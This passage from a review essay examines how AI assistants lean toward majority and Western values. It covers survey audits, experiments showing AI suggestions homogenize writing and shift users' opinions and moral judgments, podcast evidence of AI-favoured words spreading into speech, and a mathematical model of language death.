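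Preference tuning also does not affect every topic. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model for a chatbot called Starling by having it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of 19 countries closely matched a poll of Americans (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 results, where 1 is a perfect match). But the chatbot did not adopt this ranking. It ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral 7B did, which suggests that its ranking came from pretraining. On subjects that raters seldom see, perhaps including how to approach an elder, an assistant may keep the leanings of its pretraining text.

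### How well models fit national opinion

Ryan and colleagues tested models before and after tuning, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were about as close to Jordanians' as to Americans'. Afterwards, they were 4.5 percentage points closer to Americans'. Its answers were already 1.4 points closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, and tuning increased that gap to 3.1 points. They had been 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', but ended up 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Tuning did not significantly change how close they were to Germans' and Australians' answers relative to Americans'. The other models showed a similar pattern, but all of them date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters.

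Later audits cover more countries and stronger models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. They had models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, then scored how closely the estimates matched the real percentages in 66 countries and regions, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

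GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, so its error was about twice as large for Egypt. Although a Chinese company built the model, its answers did not fit China especially well. The amount of text in a country's language does not fully explain the scores, since the model fitted Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well.

Even a model that always gave the average of world opinion would fit some countries better than others, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average of all the human answers. The model fitted several developed countries better than that average did and most other countries worse, so a tendency to give average answers does not fully explain its lean.

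Jian and colleagues asked nine open models to play people from 59 countries, giving each simulated person two further traits, such as age and income. The models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better government. Sometimes they seemed to replace one country's views with another's. For example, over 95 percent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans, but the most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, predicted roughly 40 percent for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

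Models that were more accurate overall did not necessarily treat countries more equally. GLM-4-9B was among the models that performed less evenly across countries, and the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, performed least evenly of all. Missing information seems to be part of the problem. When Jian and colleagues gave GLM-4-9B the same group's answers to three related questions, the unevenness fell by almost half.

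### Whether the language of the question changes the values

Speakers of other languages can sometimes avoid much of a model's lean toward American answers by writing in their own language. Nine in ten Jordanians choose security over freedom, while 70 percent of Americans choose freedom. When asked in English to answer as Jordanians, Qwen2.5-72B chose freedom every time. When asked in Arabic, it put the share choosing security at 79 percent.

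Liu and colleagues tested eight languages and ten countries, and found that switching to the local language improved the fit in over 82 percent of cases. But naming the country often helped more. GPT-5's score for China was 0.835 in English and 0.860 in Chinese. Asking it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised the score to 0.895, and switching to Chinese as well added only 0.003. For Germany, switching to German without naming the country did not help GPT-5. An earlier study by Durmus and colleagues found no benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. It tested only one model, Claude, and read its opinions from the probabilities of single tokens, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

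For other tasks, the local language can be a worse choice. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with people's in several languages. The models' judgements changed with the language and generally matched people's best in English, even when those people were from China. Perhaps the models reason less well in other languages, and on moral problems this outweighs any gain in local knowledge.

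Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas, each offering one action that upholds a Chinese social value, such as harmony or patriotism, and one that sacrifices it. They gave a sample of these to four open models in six languages. Mistral-7B supported the Chinese values least when it answered in Chinese, scoring about 30 percent lower than in Russian. The two Qwen models, which come from China, varied less across languages. Evidently, prompting a model in a language does not automatically elicit the values of its speakers. Xu and colleagues took their topics from *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, so the test reflects state-promoted values more than those of any community within China.

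The languages in these tests all dominate at least one state, and models are trained on far more text in them than in a minority language such as Hakka. Someone who writes in Hakka might show an assistant whose customs apply, but might also get a worse answer.

### Country and social position

National comparisons miss differences between people in the same country, such as a Swedish professor and a Swedish cleaner. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, which are recent though no longer the newest. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, without being asked to play a role, and the researchers scored how close its most common answer was to each respondent's.

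The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in fit between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was 0.04. The gap between Sweden, the best-fitting country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09, larger than the gap for any social characteristic. The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that all countries had a similar social make-up, so Bulgaria's lower score was not simply due to having fewer graduates or more poor people.

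Country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Country and those characteristics together explained 28 to 43 percent.

How much country explained depended on the questions. In twenty-one of them, the respondent reads about an imaginary person who cares about, say, tradition or success, and rates how similar they are to that person. On these questions, country explained much less for six of the ten models. Europeans may share many abstract values while disagreeing about what their governments should do, and the broader set of questions partly measures national politics.

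### What a survey of a model can establish

Models' survey answers depend heavily on how they are generated. Libovický gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and varied the method. When Mistral explained its reasoning and picked each word at random according to its probability, averaging its answers over many runs gave a distance of 0.022 from American opinion, about as large as the differences between Western countries. When it always picked the most probable word, the distance rose to 0.188. Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the human populations compared, differ by only 0.069. Depending on the method, a researcher could therefore present the same model as close to American opinion or as further from it than any country in the comparison.

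Other choices matter less, at least for comparing countries. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the countries' scores correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or above. Libovický cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that found that models are quite sensitive to changes in wording and answer options. The two results are compatible, because individual answers can change while a model's answers overall still match those from the United States better than those from Egypt.

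A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers are linked. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links differed between populations. The countries compared were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while Mistral, in the set-up that came closest to American averages, was 1.62 from Americans.

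Role-play tests have a different problem, because a model that predicts what Egyptians think may simply have read the survey results. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and findings. Knowing Egyptian opinion is useful, but an assistant with that knowledge may still give every Egyptian user advice based on American norms. Tests without role-play come closer to the assistant's default behaviour, although few users ask an assistant to rate its agreement from 1 to 10. Some models also favour the middle of the scale, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, which keeps their answers fairly close to everyone's.

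A model's answers to questions about values may not predict its behavior. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, cite research that found a systematic gap between stated values and actions in social situations and moral dilemmas. Xu and colleagues designed their dilemmas with this gap in mind, but choosing an action from a list still differs from advising a real person. Another limitation is that questions in the World Values Survey may not measure the same thing outside rich democracies, as Alemán and Woods warn (cited by Wightman and colleagues).

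The lean towards rich Western countries is still fairly well established, because it appears across different surveys and methods of extracting answers. Jian and colleagues found the same main pattern when they repeated their analysis on a second international survey. These audits are much weaker evidence of how large the lean is in conversation, or how often it changes the advice users receive.

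### Minorities inside the national average

A good national score can hide a poor fit with a minority. If a model scores 0.90 for the 95 percent of a country who belong to the majority and 0.50 for everyone else, its national score is still 0.88.

The surveys' design makes such cases hard to find. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's people, so speakers of smaller languages usually answer in another language. To isolate the effect of language, Liu and colleagues kept only countries where everyone had answered in the same language, which excluded the places where a minority language was most visible. Jian and colleagues divided each country by gender, age, education and income, but not by ethnicity or language.

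The European study is more informative. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored about 0.01 below the average. Immigrants from outside the West and their children also scored below average, but the gap between them and people with a Western immigrant background was less than 0.01. These gaps are small compared with the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Differences by religion were larger. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any social group, and Orthodox Christians also scored well below Protestants.

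Part of the religious gap may come from questions about gender equality and homosexuality, on which most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Part may come from geography, because many Orthodox Christians live in countries that the models fit poorly anyway. The category of people outside the ethnic majority is also broad enough to include both a recent immigrant in Berlin and a Hungarian speaker whose family has lived in Romania for centuries, so its average may not describe either person well.

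Studies of raters are consistent with the religious gap. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites two that found models mispredict minority raters' preferences even when they predict the majority's well.

This evidence concerns opinions more than manners. The surveys cover how much people trust their families, but not who should speak to a great-uncle first. A model could match Hakka speakers' answers to every survey question and still advise the man in Taiwan to raise the sale himself. To find out whether assistants do this, researchers would have to collect Hakka families' advice on real situations and compare it with the advice assistants give in both Hakka and Mandarin.

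## What experiments show about users' writing, speech and opinions

An assistant that leans towards majority norms changes nothing until someone acts on its answers. The man in Taiwan might read the advice about his great-uncle and still do what his mother would have told him. Most experiments on users have measured what people write while an assistant is helping them. Fewer have measured what people think or say afterwards, which matters more to a community because children learn from what their parents do unaided.

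### Indians and Americans with the same suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) ran the experiment closest to the question, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics bring out customs that an outsider could observe, and the email brings out less visible values, such as respect for rank. While writing, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The others wrote without suggestions. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey as people typed, and pressing Tab inserted them.

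Suggestions cut the Indians' average time per piece by 35 percent and the Americans' by 30 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more, because the Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure divides a writer's overall speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so people who accept more will tend to score lower even if every suggestion helps them equally. The Indians accepted more, 25 percent of the suggestions they saw compared with 19 percent for the Americans. About half the text in the Indians' pieces came from the model, and they changed or deleted accepted suggestions slightly more often than the Americans did. The suggestions may have suited them less well, but people writing in a second language may also want more help.

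To find out whether the two groups' writing converged, Agarwal and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content and style get similar lists. They then compared pairs of lists by *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 1 / (1 × 1.41), or 0.71. The similarity is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when a · b is 0.

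The average similarity between an Indian's piece and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote alone and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions. Pieces also became more alike within each country, as one would expect when everyone takes phrases from the same model. To see who had moved towards whom, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote alone. Suggestions raised Indians' average similarity to Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), and Americans' similarity to Indians' unaided writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and Agarwal and colleagues report no test of the difference between them. Their significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of pieces as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the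 results look more certain than they are.

A second method, which used a program trained to guess a writer's country, gave a similar result. The program was right for 90.6 percent of unaided pieces and 83.5 percent of pieces written with suggestions. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, though always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the people with suggestions. The emails don't mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have affected style as well as topics. Grammar correction does not explain the change, since errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

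Indian participants often rejected the model's ideas about what to write. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival, but about 14 percent of Indians with suggestions chose Christmas, compared with 12.5 percent of those without. No Indian wrote about the first celebrity the model suggested. Three people with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of those without, but that is too few to show that the suggestions changed people's choices.

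The AI suggestions changed how Indian participants described their choices more than what they chose. Someone unfamiliar with India could have written some of the descriptions produced with suggestions. One participant writing alone about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and honouring cows, while another writing with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Biryani was made in the Malabar style with nutmeg in one unaided description, while a description written with suggestions mentioned only "rich flavors and spices".

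These results don't establish that the writers had changed. A woman who accepts the suggestion "joyous celebrations" to finish a paid task may still worship Laxmi as before. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed everyone's values only once, after the writing, to confirm that the two groups differed. No participant then wrote another piece without suggestions.

### Emails to a superior in Japan and America

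Writing in a second language might make people unusually willing to accept suggestions. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their native languages. Each participant wrote three messages to a supervisor, which between them asked a favour, disagreed with a decision and refused a task. They wrote the first without help. For the other two they could request a complete draft, one blunt and one full of apologies and indirect requests. A draft of the second kind, asking for time off for a friend's wedding, includes the line "I apologize for this selfish request".

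Sakai and colleagues counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness or deference per 100 words. Without a draft, the Japanese participants used significantly more of them than the American participants. With the blunt draft, the Japanese participants' count fell by 3.7, while the deferential draft changed it by 0.2. For the American participants, the deferential draft raised the count by 4.9, and the blunt one changed it by 0.5.

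So people's emails changed most when the draft went against their own custom, in large part because they kept most of the draft. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the finished emails came from it. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the blunt draft than of the deferential one, which suggests they noticed the problem, but they edited far too little to restore their own level of deference.

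The result for the Americans shows that the effect does not require a Western assistant. Any assistant whose style differs from the user's can have it, so a model trained mainly on Mandarin could affect Hakka manners the way an American model affects Indian ones.

The shift would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Sakai and colleagues picked the pairs of drafts that differed most. All three current models they tested, including GPT-5.5, wrote more deferential drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, so writing in Japanese gives a Japanese employee some protection. Writing in Mandarin doesn't protect the man in Taiwan, because the assistant can't infer from the language how his family approaches an elder.

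AI-assisted emails could also affect recipients who have never used an assistant. Sakai and colleagues expect people who receive blunter messages to adjust their idea of what is normal, and Sourati and colleagues point out that people tend to match the tone of those they write to. The experiment ended before anyone replied, so it didn't test whether recipients' own writing changed.

### Opinions

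Researchers have more often asked people directly whether an assistant changed their minds. In the best-known early experiment, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people adopted an assistant's view of social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the experiment had more than 1,500 participants and that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

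*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments, which several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some had autocomplete suggestions written to favour it, some first read a list of the same arguments, and some wrote with no help. Those with suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those without help. The list had a weaker effect, so it mattered that people saw the arguments while they were writing.

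In the second experiment, 1,097 people had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and their views again moved towards the assistant's. Warning some people beforehand that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

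Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, offers a possible reason. A suggestion appears just as writers are deciding what to say next, so it can influence their thinking even if they reject the wording. The study does not establish cause and effect. Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it.

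Researchers had told these assistants to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant seldom argues so consistently for one position, and most people have spent less time thinking about fracking than living with their relatives. The half-point shift therefore does not reliably indicate how far the man in Taiwan would change his views on deference. The experiments also measured opinions only once after the writing, so the shift might have faded within days.

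### Moral values, and what lasts two weeks

Three experiments from 2026 tested something closer to values, and all three measured people again after the conversation had ended.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from fixed moral rules and one that argued for whatever would produce the most overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged it again. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot then gave more weight to rules than the other group did (effect size 0.90), while the other group gave more weight to consequences (0.98). Two weeks later the effect sizes were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to how people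 evaluated public policies.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found even larger effects in a smaller group. Fifty-three people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and four with a control chatbot. Their judgments changed only after they talked with the persuading chatbot, and the change was larger two weeks later. These conversations did not affect how severely they would punish the act. Participants rated both chatbots equally convincing and did not notice that one was trying to change their judgments.

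In both cases, though, people judged scenarios they had discussed with the chatbot, so they may have remembered an argument about a particular case without changing how they would approach a new one. The chatbots were also trying to persuade them.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, avoided both problems. They asked 200 American adults each to advise people on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, three quarters of them first talked it over for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed text of AI-written considerations.

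After the conversations, people put more weight on personal goals relative to obligations than those who had only read the text. Effect sizes ranged from 0.37 to 0.51, and all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and influence, while concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values had converged in direction or that their advice had become more alike. The conversations took longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

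A shift that lasts a quarter of an hour may affect a single decision, though it will not change how someone raises children. The man in Taiwan might ask his question, feel slightly more entitled to his share of the money, and write to his great-uncle before the feeling passes. He might also ask such questions every week. No participant in these experiments had repeated conversations over months, so it is unknown whether small shifts accumulate or fade each time.

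### Words that moved into speech

Someone who says a word without a screen in front of them has adopted it, at least for the moment, so researchers have looked in speech for words that AI models overuse. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), for example, looks for 34 such words in science and technology podcasts, comparing about 11 million words from before ChatGPT's release with as many from after it. A rise alone would be weak evidence of AI influence, because word use changes for many reasons.

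Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, went further in ruling out other causes. Their latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. They first had GPT models polish human-written texts, then scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions. "Delve", the word that set off the quarrel between Paul Graham and his Nigerian and Indian critics, scored at or near the top.

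They then estimated how common "delve" would have been if ChatGPT had not existed, using a *synthetic control*. This is a weighted average of other words that the models neither favour nor avoid:

effect = actual frequency − weighted average frequency of the comparison words

They chose the weights so that the average followed "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Close synonyms such as "explore" would make poor comparison words, since ChatGPT might have affected them too. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 63 percent. The rise was around 30 percent in education and business podcasts, though less certain, and there was no rise in sports podcasts.

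Yakura and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Presenters might have been reading scripts written by ChatGPT, so the study kept only conversations that a trained program classified as spontaneous.
- Transcription software can change over time. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common in 2020, probably for this reason. The team therefore transcribed every podcast with the same program.
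- The words might already have been spreading. When the team pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, the average trend for the favoured words stayed flat.

Other words showed the same pattern. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common after the release, 13 of them clearly so.

An experiment with 496 native English speakers tested whether individuals pick up a chatbot's words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, whereas linguists say television viewers usually know when they have picked up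 a catchphrase. But people copy one another's words about as much in conversation, and the experiment followed participants for only minutes.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level the synthetic control predicted. In science and technology podcasts, it was 15 percent below. By then the press had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it. Words that were mocked less, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common.

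This is the best evidence that assistants change how people talk when they are not using one. It concerns individual English words used by podcasters, which is a much smaller change than giving up a grammar or a language. For a minority, the fall of "delve" may matter as much as its rise. English speakers dropped the word after newspapers pointed it out, and a small community would need someone to notice similar changes in its own speech.

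### When users resist

People don't accept everything an assistant offers. In the email experiment, 97 percent of Japanese participants but only 64 percent of American participants called up the draft both times. One American who never called it up said that writing alone "feels more genuine". Sakai and colleagues excluded everyone who had skipped a draft, so their results describe only people who were willing to use one.

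Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried to get people to rely less on AI suggestions. They gave 149 Indians and Americans two of the four writing tasks from Agarwal and colleagues' study. Before writing, some saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions on matters such as religion, trust and family. Among people who saw only this chart, the share of text written by the AI fell from 36 to 24 percent. Their essays were also less alike and contained more personal stories, such as one about a cornbread recipe that the women of a small town envied.

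Two other versions of the chart had no clear effect on how much AI text people kept. In one, participants first answered the same questions about themselves. In the other, they also saw their answers beside the AI's, which Gao and colleagues had expected to work best. Each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the one positive result could be partly luck. The chart also did little to improve the email asking for leave, which stayed vague and impersonal in every group.

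The chart is consistent with the failed warnings in Williams-Ceci's experiments because the two measured different things. People who know that an assistant has values may use fewer of its words but still be affected by its ideas. This would fit the finding that opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

Gao and colleagues also found that people whose values differed more from the chart took less text from the AI. Even so, the Indians in the study took 44 percent of their text from it, compared with 18 percent for the Americans. Minorities may therefore rely heavily on an assistant even when they disagree with its values, because they can still need its help with English.

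### Communities that no one has followed

None of these experiments measured the norms of a minority community before and after it began using assistants. The participants were mostly people who take paid online studies in the United States, India or Japan. The Indians in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment reported 18 languages between them, but Agarwal and colleagues treated them as one group, and warn that doing so can hide what is happening to smaller cultures within India.

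The experiments also did not directly measure effects on family life, such as what participants taught their children or whether they had stopped asking their mothers for advice. Researchers counted apologies in an email to an imaginary boss, but did not check whether employees apologized less in person a year later. The longest follow-up was two weeks after a conversation.

For a study of this kind, researchers would need to record how people in a community make requests of their elders, unaided and in their own language, before assistants become common there. They would then need to repeat the recordings over several years and compare them with recordings from a similar community where few people use assistants. The research on television had villages to compare because hills and late transmitters left some without a signal. Assistants reach anyone with a phone, so comparison communities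 are becoming harder to find. The podcast study could cover speech from as early as 2017 because millions of hours of English conversation were already online. Few minority languages have an archive like that, and where people already use assistants every day, it is too late to record how they spoke before.

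## When the assistant works better in the majority language

Suppose a developer removed the lean towards majority norms, and the assistant told the man in Taiwan to send his aunt to sound out his great-uncle. The advice would follow his family's custom, but he would still ask for it and receive it in Mandarin, because the assistant understands Mandarin better than Hakka. He would be using Mandarin for a conversation he used to have with his mother in Hakka.

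This second route to erosion requires only that the assistant work better in the majority language and that people speak both languages. If enough Hakka speakers switch to Mandarin for homework, official letters and family advice, Hakka will fall out of use for these purposes, even though switching for one question doesn't feel like giving up a language.

### What the gap consists of

Models answer the same questions less accurately in some languages than in others. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) averaged the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models scored 64.6 percent in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 percent in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 percent in African languages. Newer models do better across languages, but the test covers only 29 languages, and Hakka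 isn't one of them. Models also do worse in some widely spoken languages. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) cite research in which GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini all handled the same tasks better in English than in Bangla, Hindi or Urdu.

Written tests may understate the problem for Hakka, which many people speak but few write. Its speakers need an assistant that can understand speech, and a system that writes decent Hakka may still transcribe it badly. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chen-Chi Chang therefore warns against judging inclusion by a list of supported languages.

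Using a small language can also cost more per word. Companies usually charge software developers by the token, and the program that divides text into tokens keeps common words whole but breaks up rare ones. The Mandarin character for "I" is usually a single token, while Hakka writers in Taiwan use a rarer character that can take up to four. Extra tokens also slow the answer down and use up the limited space a model has for a conversation. These problems come from the engineering rather than the language. Bush and colleagues cite research in which much of the disparity between languages shrank when researchers controlled for how the text was divided and how much of it the models were trained on.

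Even a fluent answer can be about the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that chatbots can infer which country's rules apply from the language of the question. A Hungarian speaker in Romania who asks in Hungarian how to register a business might get an accurate account of the procedure in Hungary. It would make sense for that person to ask in Romanian, even if the assistant's Hungarian is good. The study did not measure how often such answers mislead people.

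### Which language people choose

Daepp and Slaughter also analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who mainly wrote in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population who knew English. In Europe and the Americas it was generally lower, so many people who could have used English kept to another language. Most languages in which models scored below about 65 percent on MMLU-ProX, even Arabic, were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that score, use rose with accuracy. African languages were almost absent.

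We would expect this if people turn to English when their own language works badly, but people who know English may also have been the first to try a chatbot. In two thirds of the countries, most users used Copilot mainly for schoolwork. This was especially common in poorer countries, where many pupils have to do their assignments in English whatever they speak at home. Daepp and Slaughter describe their results and make no claim about causes.

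The study by Bush and colleagues is much smaller, but its participants clearly had a choice. In Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, most families speak Papiamentu, a Creole language with perhaps 300,000 speakers. Many people also use Dutch, Spanish and English. Of 42 university students, 74 percent said they mainly spoke Papiamentu with family, and 83 percent said so for friends. Dutch was the most common main language at university. With AI, 67 percent mainly used English, which was not the most common main language in any other setting.

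The students also had two short typed conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, the first about their studies and the second about local food and customs. The share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15 percent in the first to 24 percent in the second, though the rise could be due to chance. The rise was clearer among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5, from 3 to 22 percent, while the share hardly changed among the 24 who used Llama. Bush and colleagues did not assign the models at random, so differences between the two groups of students may explain this. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, got a reply in Spanish, and then wrote in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

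Nobody asked the students why they preferred English. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, which probably encouraged them to continue in it, and only afterwards did they report which language they usually use with AI. Bush and colleagues suspect that the students expected English to work best. They cite a study by Choi and colleagues, in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't think an assistant could handle. If expectations matter this much, students could keep using English even after assistants work equally well in their other languages, since a student who got nonsense in Papiamentu three years ago may never have tried again.

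People who speak only a language the assistant handles poorly may not use it at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared AI use in 147 countries. Where a low-resource language dominated, about 10 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 21 percent elsewhere. After adjustment for income, electricity, internet access and age, about 2 percentage points of the difference remained, equal to a fifth of the use in the countries with low-resource languages. The gap showed no sign of closing between 2024 and 2025.

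The estimate is shaky. Misra and colleagues made the adjustment in four ways, and in two of them the range of error included a gap of zero. Their country labels are also rough. Benin counts as a high-resource country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one, although French is the official language of both. Other ways of classifying the countries gave similar or larger gaps, though. If the estimate is about right, language keeps fewer people from using assistants than poverty does, and its main effect may be on which language people use once they have access.

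### A model of competing languages

Losing a few uses does not sound like losing a language. The best-known mathematical account of how a modest disadvantage can become fatal is the Abrams-Strogatz model. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, divide a population into speakers of language X, who make up a share *x*, and speakers of language Y, who make up the rest. A language attracts people more strongly the more speakers it has and the higher its status. The status of X is *s*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic opportunities the language offers, and the status of Y is 1 − *s*. The share speaking X then changes at this rate:

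dx/dt = c(1 − x)x^a s − cx(1 − x)^a (1 − s)

The first term is the rate at which people switch from Y to X, and the second is the rate at which they switch from X to Y. The constant *c* sets the overall speed, and *a* determines how strongly a language's share of speakers attracts new ones. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to figures from 42 regions where languages such as Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua were in decline. The value of *a* was much the same everywhere, averaging 1.31.

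The share speaking X stays constant when the two flows are equal. Setting them equal and cancelling the common factors gives:

(x / (1 − x))^(a − 1) = (1 − s) / s

When *a* is above 1, this balance is unstable. If X's share is any higher, X grows until everyone speaks it, and if it is any lower, X dies out. For *s* = 0.45, the right-hand side is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Raising that to the power 1/0.31 gives 1.91 speakers of X for every speaker of Y, so X needs a share of about 66 percent. If *s* falls to 0.40, the ratio rises to 3.70 and the share to about 79 percent. A language that 70 percent of people speak would therefore go from slowly gaining speakers to slowly losing them.

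An assistant that works badly in X could lower *s* by making X less useful, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers cannot observe *s* directly and have to infer it from the decline they are trying to explain. The thresholds are very sensitive to *a*, which varied between regions with a standard deviation of 0.25. If *a* were 1.56, the same fall in status would raise the threshold from 59 to 67 percent. If it were 1.06, the threshold would be 97 percent even before the fall.

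The threshold matters only for a language that most local people still speak, such as Papiamentu. A language with fewer speakers and lower status than its rival, such as Hakka, is always below the threshold, so the model predicts extinction with or without AI. A worse assistant would only speed up the decline. For a language that 20 percent of people speak, the fall in status from 0.45 to 0.40 makes the decline about a third faster.

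A language's status can also rise. Abrams and Strogatz cite French in Quebec, which laws, schools and advertising helped to protect. When they extended the model so that status responded to a language's decline, both languages could survive.

### What changes when people speak both

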